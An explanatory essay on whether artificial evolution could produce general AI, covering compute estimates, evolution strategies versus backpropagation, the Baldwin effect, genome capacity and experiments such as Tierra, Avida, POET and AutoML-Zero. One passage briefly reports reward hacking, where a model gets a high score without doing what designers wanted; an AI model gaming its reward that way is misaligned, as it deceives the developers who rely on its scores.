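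This can be a huge handicap. Suppose the best response depends on whether an odd number of the facts in some unknown subset are true, and all situations are equally likely. Any guess based on the wrong subset will be right exactly half the time, so no wrong guess scores better than any other. With 100 facts there are about 10^30 subsets, and selection can only try them one by one. A learner that sees individual examples can treat each one as an equation and solve for the subset with little more than 100 examples and about a million operations.

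An engineer can therefore beat selection by more than 20 orders of magnitude on some problems, but intelligence may not be one of them. If it were, evolution would have needed extraordinary luck to find it. Valiant's basic model also leaves out recombination and assumes that the best responses never change.

Artem Kaznatcheev's *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) shows that, in a standard model of evolution, the number of steps needed to reach even a local fitness peak can grow exponentially with the size of the genome. Biologists often assume that a population in a constant environment will soon reach such a peak, even if much higher peaks exist elsewhere. In the model, a genome has N sites, and each site's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and that of K others. When K is at least 2, some versions of the model have starting points from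 which every uphill path to a peak is this long. If the path length doubled with every ten extra sites, a genome with 1,000 sites would need about 10^30 steps.

A population on such a path keeps improving but never gets to the top in any realistic time. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes a simulator for testing a later version of this idea and connects it to the question of whether evolution can continue indefinitely, as it seems to in Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli* bacteria.

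Kaznatcheev also showed that no other evolutionary process would help in every case, including undiscovered ones and ones that sometimes lower fitness. This depends on a standard but unproven assumption that some problems of finding a local optimum have no efficient solution. If it holds, an engineer can't guarantee success just by choosing mutations more cleverly.

But the theorem is about the worst cases. It doesn't show that such landscapes are common, or that brains evolved on one. Unlike a population in nature, an engineer can also replace a bad landscape by changing the fitness function or the way the genome describes the candidate.

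### Selection compared with gradients

Engineers train nearly all modern neural networks by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope shows how the score would change if that weight increased slightly. A procedure called backpropagation calculates all the slopes in one backward pass through the network. Running the network forward and then backpropagating takes about three times as much computation as running it forward alone. The computer then changes every weight a little in the direction that improves the score.

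Evolution strategies are a family of evolutionary algorithms that estimate the gradient using only scores. The computer makes m copies of the network, adds random changes to the weights of each, and calculates

estimated gradient = (1/(m × σ)) × the sum over all copies of F(θ + σε) × ε

Here θ is the list of current weights, ε is a new list of random numbers for each copy, σ sets the size of the changes, and F is the score. Changes that led to high scores count for more in the sum, so the estimate tends to point in a direction that raises the score.

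As an example, take a network with two weights, a and b, both starting at 0, and a score of 3a + b. The true gradient is (3, 1). With σ = 0.1 and four copies, one set of random draws gives:

| Random numbers ε | Score F | F × ε / σ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −1.2) | 0.03 | (0.15, −0.36) |
| (−1.0, 0.3) | −0.27 | (2.70, −0.81) |
| (1.4, 0.6) | 0.48 | (6.72, 2.88) |
| (−0.2, 0.9) | 0.03 | (−0.06, 0.27) |
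| Average | | (2.38, 0.50) |

The estimate is too small, but it points in roughly the right direction. Even the copy with the worst score, which natural selection would have discarded, was useful, because its failure suggests that the opposite change would help.

The trouble is that each copy changes all the weights at once but returns only one score. When the computer estimates the slope for one weight, the random changes to all the others act as noise. In a network with n weights, all n slopes suffer from this. If the score is a weighted sum, as it is here, the typical error in the whole estimate, as a multiple of the true gradient's length, is

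√((n + 1)/m)

With two weights and four copies, the typical error is 87%, so the draws in the table, with an error of only 25%, were lucky. With a billion weights, reducing the typical error to 100% takes about a billion copies. Backpropagation gets the exact slopes with the computation of three runs, so the copies need more than 300 million times as much computation.

Backpropagation is the clearest example of a large saving over blind variation, and the saving grows with the size of the network. But it only works if the score changes smoothly with the weights and the computer can trace how the weights affect the score. Often it can't, for instance when the score is whether a robot fell over or a program passed a test.

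Engineers usually handle such cases with reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and training makes the successful ones more likely. When a reward comes only after thousands of actions, it is hard to tell which of them led to it. An evolution strategy avoids this problem by changing the weights only before each trial, so its noise doesn't depend directly on the number of actions.

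In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used this approach to train a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes on 1,440 processor cores. On Atari video games, it was competitive with a reinforcement-learning method of the time, but needed three to ten times as much game experience. It was easy to spread over many machines because they only had to exchange scores and random-number seeds. The networks it trained were tiny by current standards, and many researchers thought the method would fail on much larger ones.

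Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, showed that evolution strategies could fine-tune language models with billions of weights for particular tasks. They started with models that had already been trained and varied all the weights. They report that, compared with established reinforcement-learning methods, evolution strategies coped better with long tasks and delayed rewards, gave more stable training, and were less prone to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the designers wanted.

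They used only about 30 copies per round. By the formula above, the typical error with a billion weights should be nearly 6,000 times as large as the true gradient. The search probably worked anyway because most random changes hardly affect the score of a model that is already well trained, so errors in those directions do little harm. The harmful error then depends on the number of directions that affect the score, which may be far smaller than the number of weights.

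*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) applies the method to a different problem, making a model's statements about whether it knows something match its actual answers. The score depends on how well two separate outputs match, and an evolution strategy can use such a score directly. The paper says that standard training can't, because it learns from the error of a single run. This is true of ordinary training on single examples, but reinforcement learning could also reward a pair of outputs, so the evolution strategy is probably just more convenient.

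These results don't show that evolution could have produced the language models. Gradient descent had already trained them on huge amounts of text, so some altered copies could get a useful score. If the weights were random, every copy would fail a difficult reasoning task, and the scores would give no information about how to change the weights. Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues did train a language model from scratch in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), but it was small.

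### What a fresh search would lack

Evolution may have had advantages that an engineer would find hard to replace, even though natural selection looks like a poor search method that any engineer could improve. Baum argues that there have been far too few creatures for evolution to have searched the possible genomes by brute force. Even 10^40 creatures, his highest estimate, could try every combination of only about 130 bits, or 65 letters of DNA, while the human genome has 3 billion letters.

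Evolution must therefore have had help from the way genomes are organised, from smooth paths of improvement, or from both. Billions of years of selection have shaped today's genomes, and a small change to one can have a large, coordinated effect. For example, a single mutation can make a fruit fly grow complete legs where its antennae should be. This doesn't help the fly, but it shows that evolution can move a whole working structure without having to find it again.

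Suppose a search has to change ten bits at once, and each flips with a probability of one in a hundred. The right combination will appear, on average, once in 10^20 copies. If the genome contains a switch that changes all ten together, only the switch has to flip, which happens once in a hundred copies. A search without the switch needs 10^18 times as many candidates, which could cancel most of the savings from better tests and smaller populations.

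Cotra puts the size of the genome at about 750 megabytes, while the brain it helps to build has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Evolution therefore searched over short genomes, a much smaller space than all possible wirings of a brain. She doubts that researchers could quickly design a similar encoding, because they would have to work out how the genome directs brain development or invent something equally effective. It is also unclear whether gradient descent would work well on such an encoding.

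Evolving a good encoding from nothing could take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of bacteria and similar single-celled organisms alive today at 4 to 6 × 10^30. Simulating that many cells for 3 billion years, at just one FLOP per second each, would take about 5 × 10^47 FLOP, or 5 million times the evolution anchor.

An engineer would not have to repeat all of evolution's search. Engineers can copy the useful features of genomes that biologists already know about, such as duplicated genes and switches that control whole groups of genes. They can also give the search working pieces of software to rearrange, or use a language model to propose changes that a competent programmer might make. These shortcuts work well if the parts needed for a mind resemble things people have already written or understood. Otherwise, the search will have to find those parts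 by itself.

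## Did evolution produce minds, or brains that learn?

Natural selection shaped minds only indirectly. It changed genomes, the genomes built brains, and the brains acquired most of their knowledge during life. So what a rerun of evolution would have to find depends on how much of a human mind comes from selection and how much from learning.

### Two loops

Selection on genomes is the outer loop, and each animal's learning during its life is the inner loop. The outer loop takes one step per generation, and its only information is which animals left descendants. The inner loop changes the connections between neurons from moment to moment, using what the animal sees, hears and feels. An animal's genes don't pass on what it learned.

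Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that evolution also shapes what animals learn, because it determines what they find pleasant or painful. An animal that likes sugar, for example, will learn where the fruit is.

Running both loops on a computer takes a lot of computation because the inner loop has to run for every candidate in the outer loop. Cotra estimates that a human brain does about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years. Testing 1,000 human-sized brains in each of 10,000 generations, with 32 years of learning for each brain, would take 10^31 FLOP, or 20,000 times as much as a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

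Abrantes and colleagues tried to avoid this by removing the outer loop. In a simulation, the programmer can reward agents directly for surviving and spreading their genes, so learning alone makes them fitter. In two simple simulated worlds, their agents survived and spread their genes better than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. But people had designed the learning algorithm, which is the part that evolution had to produce without a designer.

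### What fits in a genome

At two bits per letter, the human genome's 750 megabytes come to about 6 × 10^9 bits. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared the genome's capacity with the information needed to list every connection in a brain. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each. Naming the neuron at the far end of a connection means picking one out of 10^11, which takes about 37 bits. The full list therefore takes

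10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

This is about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold, and it doesn't include the strength of each connection.

The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has a genome large enough to specify its neural wiring. Listing the 7,000 or so connections between its 302 neurons takes only about 58,000 bits, and its genome of 100 million letters could hold that list more than 3,000 times over. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

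A short rule can produce a lot of wiring, so the size of the human genome doesn't by itself prove that the rest of the brain's wiring comes from learning. Zador gives the example of a grid in which every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, which takes one rule however many neurons there are. But the genome is too small to specify 10^14 connections that each have to be set independently.

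Much of what an adult knows, such as the French word for bread, doesn't follow from any general rule of brain growth. A baby adopted from abroad grows up speaking the language of its new family. According to *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, genes specify the coarse attributes of a neural system, and experience then refines them in an environment that contains more information than the genes can represent.

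Even so, 750 megabytes can hold a lot of useful design. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, because many animals are competent before they have had time to learn much. Spiders can hunt from birth, and colts can walk within hours. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

He makes a similar point about children. One system learned to answer questions about pictures from more than 10^7 labelled examples. To get that many, a child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for nearly four months.

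The genome often supplies a structure that experience fills in. Young rats form a map of space in the hippocampus the first time they explore outside the nest, but the map's contents depend on where they go. Selection therefore produced brains prepared to learn particular things quickly. A general learning rule evolved without this preparation may need far more experience than a child gets.

### How learning can guide evolution

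Learning can also make the outer loop's search easier. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) showed this with a deliberately extreme simulation. A small neural network has 20 possible connections, and it helps its owner only if all 20 are set correctly. There are 2^20 (about a million) possible settings, and all the wrong ones are equally useless, so selection alone does no better than random search.

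Each organism has 20 genes, one for each connection. A gene can set its connection correctly, set it wrongly, or leave it as a switch for learning to set. The population has 1,000 organisms, and at the start a quarter of the genes are correct, a quarter are wrong and half are switches. An organism learns by trying up to 1,000 random settings of its switches, and it stops if it finds the good network.

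Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin effect*, give the scoring rule. An organism that has the good network from birth gets a fitness of 20. One that finds it on guess number g gets

1 + 19 × (1 − g/1000)

An organism that never finds the good network scores 1. A single wrong gene makes finding it impossible, and the chance that an organism in the first generation has no wrong genes is (3/4)^20, or about 0.3%. So only about three of the first 1,000 organisms could learn the good network. The next table applies the scoring rule to organisms with no wrong genes.

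| Switches left to learning | Chance that a guess succeeds | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 13 | 1 in 8,192 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 19.9 |
| 0 | No guess needed | 20 |

Without learning, only the last row would score above 1. With learning, each additional correct gene raises the average score, so selection can favor organisms that have only some of the correct genes. Parents pass on their genes but not the switch settings they learned. Correct genes still spread because organisms with more of them usually learn sooner and leave more offspring. Once most genes are correct, another correct gene raises the score only slightly, so selection does little to replace the last few switches.

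This is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that behaviour animals first had to learn could later become innate. Fontanari and Santos argue that Hinton and Nowlan's runs showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. To see whether the good network became innate, they let the simulation continue until every organism had the same genes. All 20 genes ended up correct in 16.7% of runs, compared with an estimated one run in ten million without learning.

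The benefit depends heavily on the setup. If only a tenth of the genes were correct at the start and a tenth wrong, learning would improve the odds by 24 orders of magnitude instead of six. But if switches are rare at the start, learning makes the good network less likely to become innate. Learning can also be too easy, because organisms that learn almost immediately gain little from better genes.

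An engineer would save less computation than these figures suggest. A thousand organisms with up to a thousand guesses each can make a million guesses in one generation. That is about the number of possible networks, so a computer could try them all instead.

Learning reduces the number of organisms evolution needs, and Hinton and Nowlan note that in nature a guess takes much less time and energy than producing a new organism. But on a computer, testing a guess may take as much computation as testing a new candidate. The evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP already includes the computation animals' brains did while learning, so the Baldwin effect is no reason to reduce that estimate.

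The simulation is more relevant to the question of luck. If some evolutionary steps required many changes at once, animals that could learn might have taken them without an extraordinary coincidence, but only if they could recognise success when they stumbled on it. Nobody knows how often such steps occurred, and Fontanari and Santos think structures that are useless until complete are unlikely to exist in nature.

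### Which part of AI training corresponds to evolution?

Developers usually start a neural network with random weights, adjust them by gradient descent in a long training run, and then keep them fixed while people use the model. Researchers disagree about whether the training run is more like evolution or a lifetime of learning.

| In biology | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
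|---|---|---|
| Selection on genomes | The training run | Engineers inventing better learning algorithms |
| The genome | The trained weights | The code that sets up the training run |
| Learning during life | What the model picks up while people use it | The training run |

An artificial neural network that starts from random weights has none of the preparation that an animal inherits, so training has to supply what evolution gave the animal. Zador therefore suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning", the usual term for training on labelled examples.

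The amount of training experience also seems too large for one lifetime. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text, which Cotra equates to about 100 human lifetimes of reading. The trained model could then pick up some new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. In this sense, a slow process produced a faster learner, as evolution did.

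Training works more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution, because gradient descent changes connections directly, as learning does, whereas evolution can affect them only through the genome. Steven Byrnes argues for this view in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, comparing the genome to the code that engineers write and an adult to the trained model. The relative sizes also match, since the code is short compared with the weights, just as the genome is short compared with a list of the brain's connections.

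Byrnes expects people to design the learning algorithm that becomes general AI. He argues against the forecast that an automated search will design it and its programmers won't understand it. In his view, automated search works best for programs that are extremely complicated but take little computation to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run but rely on a few simple principles that people can work out. He adds that people invented all the well-known ones.

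The argument about compute is a good one, since even a modest search over human-sized brains would take 10^31 FLOP. Byrnes's historical argument has an important exception, because nobody wrote the procedure GPT-3 used to learn from its prompt. He accepts that this is a kind of learning, but doubts that it could be enough for general AI by itself. The exception matters more now because newer models can do much longer and harder tasks without changing their weights. However, people still write the algorithms that train these models.

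Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, also thinks AI should learn as animals do during their lives, but denies that language models do this. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that animals learn from the consequences of their own actions and have no correct answers to copy.

The same year, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, told Patel that training on text is "crappy evolution", because it gives a model a useful starting point, as evolution does for a zebra that can run soon after birth, but does so by imitating what people have written. He said this training adds both knowledge and general abilities, including the ability to learn from a prompt.

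Training a language model seems best described as a mixture of evolution and learning. Training has to make up for the lack of any inheritance, but its method is closer to learning than to selection. It also uses text written by people who had already been shaped by both evolution and learning. No single biological process does all this, so none provides an obvious total to compare with a training run.

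### From 10^24 to 10^41

Cotra calculated separate compute totals for a lifetime, a search over something like a genome, and evolution. The next table compares them with a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Comparison | Calculation | Total (FLOP) | Multiple of 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds | 10^24 | 1/500 |
| Genome | 10^16 FLOP/s × 1.7 × 10^8 seconds × 2 × 10^9 trials | 3 × 10^33 | 6 million |
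| Evolution | 10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 |

For the genome estimate, Cotra imagined a program that does ten times as much computation per second as a human brain but has only about 7.5 × 10^8 adjustable numbers, one for each byte of the genome. She assumed that each trial would cover between one and 32 years of experience, averaging about five years, or 1.7 × 10^8 seconds, because natural selection depended on how animals fared over years. She used trends in existing neural networks to estimate how much data the program would need. Her total works out to roughly two billion trials, or two or three for each adjustable number.

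The choice of comparison therefore changes the answer by up to 17 orders of magnitude, mainly because the totals measure different things. The lifetime total is the computation needed to run one human learner, given its inherited design. The evolution total is the computation it took for natural selection to produce such a design. The genome total depends on engineers being able to search for a design with modern training methods and describe it as compactly as a genome does.

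The largest training runs have already used about 500 times the lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP, which is evidence that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough for the learning methods people have used so far. But a child also starts with the inherited preparation, so this doesn't show that these methods are 500 times less efficient than a brain. The estimates of the brain's speed mentioned earlier, from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, would also put the lifetime total anywhere from 10^21 to 7 × 10^30 FLOP, and the upper end is far beyond any training run.

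Even if a lifetime was the right comparison, Cotra thought the requirement would probably be about a thousand times higher than 10^24 FLOP, or 10^27, because AI models needed much more data than people and lacked their inborn knowledge. She then raised this to about 10^28, reasoning that companies would already have built such systems if the computation were so affordable.

She was also sceptical of the genome estimate. A program that compact would have to do millions of operations per adjustable number at each step, whereas typical neural networks do between one and 100. By the same reasoning, researchers could have trained a mouse-sized program to learn a new video game in about an hour for

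10^11 FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds × 7.5 × 10^8 trials = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP

In 2020, Cotra estimated that it would cost about $2.25 million, but nobody had done it. Language models can now learn many new tasks from a few examples, but the large ones have hundreds of times more weights than her program would, so they don't show that such a compact design would work.

### What brains learn from one another

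People with brains much like ours have existed for a few hundred thousand years, but writing is only about 5,000 years old. In that time, about 200 generations, people went from clay tablets to computers. Selection could have added at most 200 bits over those generations under Worden's limit of one bit per generation, and only a quarter of a megabyte even at MacKay's much higher rate of 10,000 bits per generation.

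Most of this growth in ability came from culture, the knowledge and skills that people learn from one another. Without culture, most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. People can pass on their discoveries, so each generation can start with more knowledge than the last.

Evolution produced brains that learn much faster than evolution does, and their achievements soon far exceeded what evolution had built into people. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that this leap had causes specific to evolution, so it doesn't support some people's expectation of a similar leap from AI training. One plausible cause is that people's knowledge was lost when they died, until culture preserved it. AI developers don't start with that problem because they can copy a model's weights.

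Culture may have been hard to start because, as Byrnes points out, early humans had no reason to share ideas if nobody was listening, and no reason to listen if nobody was sharing. Cooperation might have helped evolution in other ways too. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024) adapts Hinton and Nowlan's simulation to argue that cooperation, like learning, can guide evolution.

A rerun of evolution that stopped once it had evolved a human brain might therefore produce something like a Stone Age baby with nobody to raise it. Letting a simulated population develop its own culture could take a huge amount of compute. Roughly 10^11 people have ever lived, so at 10^24 FLOP each, their brains did about 10^35 FLOP, or somewhat less because many died young. That is a millionth of the evolution anchor, but 200 million times as much as a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

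An engineer could avoid most of this by teaching the evolved program what people already know, much as Turing proposed to educate his child machine. But the program would have to be able to learn from people. The abstract worlds that Shulman and Bostrom suggested might reward programs for solving puzzles on their own but never for listening to a teacher. The fitness function would then have to reward learning from others too, which would make each trial longer.

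Language models show how valuable this cultural inheritance is. Zador thought in 2019 that human intelligence might be only a small step beyond a mouse's, and Sutton later said much the same about squirrels. But developers built models that could write and reason in language before anyone built a machine that could live as a mouse does. They trained the models on text that people had already written, so they didn't have to repeat the thinking that produced it. An evolved program could use the same text only if the search had given it the ability to learn from language.

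## How far has evolution from simple programs got in computers?

The most ambitious experiments in artificial evolution started from very little, such as a program that could only copy itself, a few jointed blocks, or an empty list of instructions. They produced parasitic programs, logic functions, simulated swimming creatures and small learning algorithms. None came close to general AI, and most stopped producing anything new fairly soon.

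### Programs that copy themselves

Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system in which short machine-code programs share a computer's memory. He wrote the first program by hand. It had 80 instructions and only copied itself, by finding its beginning and end and copying everything in between into free memory. Random bit flips altered some of the copies. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper killed old and faulty programs. Ray set no other test, so the programs that copied themselves fastest and survived longest became common.

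Parasites soon appeared. These were programs of about 45 instructions that had lost their copying code and used a neighbour's instead. Hosts then evolved resistance, and some programs began to exploit the parasites. Programs that could reproduce only in cooperating groups evolved later, as did cheats that exploited those groups.

Ray (1995), in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, hoped that Tierra, his system of self-copying programs, would produce a parallel to the Cambrian explosion, the period over 500 million years ago in which many of the main groups of animals first appear in the fossil record. Tierra produced no such burst of new forms. Its programs became better at copying themselves and at exploiting other programs, but selection favoured nothing else.

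Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown started a successor, Avida, in 1993. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that they gave programs extra processor time for performing calculations, which let those programs copy themselves faster. In 2003, *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, used Avida to study how evolution produces a feature that needs many parts.

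The feature was a function called EQU, which takes two bits and returns 1 if they are equal. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which returns 0 if both of its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Computing EQU from the bits a and b takes at least five NANDs:

1. n = a NAND b
2. p = a NAND n
3. q = b NAND n
4. x = p NAND q
5. EQU = x NAND x

In 50 populations, the researchers also rewarded eight simpler functions, with larger rewards for those that needed more NANDs. EQU evolved in 23 of these populations. In another 50 populations they rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved. This is like the difference between scoring a hundred-bit string by its number of 1s and scoring it only when every bit is right. The value x in the fourth line is one of the simpler functions, so a program that already earned the reward for x needed only one more NAND to compute EQU.

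The populations reached EQU by many different routes, and *The evolutionary origin of complex features* reports that no particular intermediate stage was essential. The first programs to perform complex functions differed from their parents by only one or two mutations. In some cases, an earlier mutation that was harmful when it appeared was a necessary step.

The experiment is good evidence that blind variation can build a complicated function when simpler ones also bring rewards. But the researchers chose all nine rewards, and a population that had earned them all could only become more efficient. The search was also tiny compared with natural evolution. According to *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, a default Avida run has at most 3,600 organisms and lasts about 10,000 generations, which makes at most about 36 million candidates. The evolution anchor is based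 on 10^31 worms.

Later researchers made the tests less predictable by adding parasites. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, a parasite could infect a host only if it performed a logic function that the host also performed. A host could escape by evolving a different function, so the parasites pushed the hosts towards more complex ones. The researchers didn't have to decide when to make the test harder, although there were still only nine functions the hosts could evolve.

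*A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* describes programs in Avida that evolved a way to count their steps, although the researchers had not designed the experiment to require measuring distance.

### Copiers from random code

Tierra and Avida both started with a hand-written program that copied itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tried starting without one. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes each. Ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions in a very simple programming language, and the rest did nothing or served as data. The computer repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could overwrite itself, and separated the halves again, without using a fitness function to select among the strings.

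In 40% of runs, strings that copied themselves took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The researchers concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another. Few takeovers came from a copier that was there at the start, since only 3 runs in 1,000 had a takeover within 128 rounds. Random mutations weren't necessary either, since about half of the runs still had a takeover when the researchers switched mutations off and fixed the order of the pairings.

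Two years later, some of the same researchers qualified this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a way to detect a copier when it first appears, rather than waiting for it to take over, which let them compare the soup with plain random sampling.

| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
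| Random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, with the byte frequencies of a soup just before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random strings in which about half the bytes are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long, and a copier has to write exactly one program's length away from where it reads.

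Sampling a whole new string changes far more bytes than one interaction does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried changing each byte with a probability of one in a hundred, close to the rate in the soup. This took about a million programs with the best mix of bytes, but 440 million with all byte values equally likely, which is 88 times as many as the soup took. Interaction therefore seems to help by shifting the soup towards a better mix of bytes, but a person can get an even better mix with one simple rule. They conclude that interaction in this system is not an unusually powerful way to search, although copiers need it to spread.

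Random search can find a copier only if the language allows a short one. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had also found self-copying programs by random search, in the language Lisp. But in a language called SUBLEQ, no copier arose in billions of executions, and the shortest one that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write took 60 bytes. They designed a variant that allowed a 25-byte copier, and none arose there either. If all 25 bytes had to be right, only about one random string in 10^60 would work.

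These results are more relevant to the origin of life than to the prospects for AI, since an engineer can simply write a copier. For AI, what happens after copying starts matters more. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor, several generations of copiers replaced one another, and the later ones were better at copying because they used faster copying instructions. The researchers leave open how much complexity could arise in such a system and whether anyone could guide it towards more useful functions.

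### Bodies, brains and obstacle courses

Other researchers gave their programs simulated bodies. In 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved creatures made of jointed blocks in a simulated physical world. Each creature's genome described both its body and the small network that controlled it, so a mutation could add a limb and the circuits to move it. Sims selected creatures for swimming, walking, jumping or following a light. In a second experiment, he selected them for winning control of a cube from a rival. A typical run evolved a population of 300 creatures for 100 generations and took about three hours on a 32-processor supercomputer.

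Some of the creatures swam like snakes or tadpoles, and others moved in ways that no animal does. They are still among the most striking products of artificial evolution. But 30,000 candidates were enough to find them because the goals were simple and the genome could repeat useful parts, such as segments and limbs. Each creature did only one thing, and nothing in its world required planning or memory of past events.

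Pontes-Filho, Olsen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Neuroevolution of Low-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to evolve networks that had to learn. The genome specified the wiring and the learning rules but not the weights, which were random at birth. The environment also changed during each network's life. For example, black food might be edible at first and poisonous later, so a network with fixed responses would eventually starve. Small networks solved this task, a similar one with logic gates, and a third that involved balancing a pole whose length changed. They were aiming at the abilities of a primitive brain, as "low-level" in the title suggests.

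In all of these experiments, people chose the task. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the computer generate tasks as well. Their agents were two-legged walkers on a two-dimensional obstacle course. POET starts with easy ground and one walker, then repeats three steps:

1. It changes existing courses to make new ones, with features such as wider gaps or rougher ground, and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers.
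2. It trains each walker on its own course, using an evolution strategy.
3. It tries walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a walker if another does better.

The third step matters because a skill learned on one course may be needed on another. POET produced walkers that could cross difficult courses which the same training method could not solve from scratch, or even by making one course gradually harder. This supports the idea that a search may need to work on apparently unrelated problems first. However, POET could change only a few features of the ground, so it would have produced only walkers however long it ran.

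### Evolving a learning algorithm

An engineer who wants general AI would rather evolve a program that learns well than one that walks well. The best-known attempt to do this from scratch is *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang et al., 2020), which used an outer loop of selection to search for the learning algorithm run in the inner loop.

Each candidate is a program with three parts. Setup runs once and sets some starting values. Predict takes an example and produces an answer. Learn then receives the correct answer and can change the memory, which holds a few single numbers, vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (tables of numbers). After training, the computer scores the candidate's predictions on new examples without running Learn.

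The instructions come from a list of 65 operations, such as adding two numbers, taking a sine, or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The researchers chose operations that students typically learn before calculus. They left out derivatives, so any program that used gradients had to evolve its own way of computing them.

In the main experiments, all the programs started empty. Each cycle of the search removed the oldest program in the population, picked ten at random, and copied the best of these. It usually mutated the copy by adding or deleting an instruction, changing an instruction's inputs or output, or replacing a whole part with random instructions.

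The largest runs used 10,000 processor cores for five days. Each core could go through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, so a run could cover roughly 10^13 to 4 × 10^13 programs, including detected duplicates that were not fully retested. If each core did 10^10 operations a second, a run took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is about a ten-millionth of a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Real and colleagues first measured how rare good programs are for a trivial problem, learning a weighted sum of eight numbers. Even when they allowed only the necessary operations and fixed the program's length, only one random program in 10 million did as well as a standard method. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this problem, and its advantage grew as the problems got harder.

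They then generated harder problems with a small neural network, the "teacher", which turned random inputs into answers. When the search scored programs on a single problem, it produced a program with the teacher's weights written into it. When it scored them on 100 problems with different weights, no fixed set of weights would work. The search then produced a program that learned the weights for each problem, as follows:

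1. Multiply the input by a first set of weights.
2. Replace negative results with zero.
3. Combine the results, using a second set of weights, to get a prediction.
4. Subtract the prediction from the correct answer to get the error.
5. Send the error back through the second set of weights, to work out how to change the first set.
6. Change both sets of weights.

The fifth step is backpropagation, although the evolved version is slightly crude. It changes the second set of weights using only whether each unit was active, whereas the exact gradient also depends on how active the unit was.

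The researchers made this result much easier to find by allowing only the 14 operations used in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, and by fixing the number of instructions in each part. The search was therefore closer to arranging known parts than to inventing backpropagation. The contrast between one problem and 100 is more informative, because it shows that a search may produce a learner only if the environment varies too much for fixed answers to work.

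In the main experiments, Predict and Learn could use any of 58 operations and vary in length. The programs had to tell two kinds of object apart in tiny pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection. To make the tests fast, the researchers reduced each picture from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. In 13 of 20 runs, the best evolved program did better on new pairs of objects than a two-layer neural network that people had designed. The researchers then tuned the constants in the best program and tested it on full-size pictures and other collections, again with two kinds of object at a time.

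| Collection | Linear method | Two-layer network | Best evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.7% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.6% | 85.1% | 88.1% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.4% | 78.4% | 80.8% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 97.9% | 98.2% | 98.6% |

The program contained several techniques that researchers already knew. It added noise to the inputs, multiplied inputs together, scaled every gradient to the same length, and made its final predictions with the sum of the weights from all its training steps. Removing the weight sum lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, while removing the noise lowered it by only 0.16 points.

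The search also adapted to its conditions. Starting from the evolved neural network, it added noise inside the network in 8 of 30 runs when there were 80 training examples, and in none of 30 runs when there were 800. When training had to be quick, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrank during training, compared with 3 of 30 when training could take longer. This is a kind of convergent evolution, and good evidence that the techniques were useful rather than accidental.

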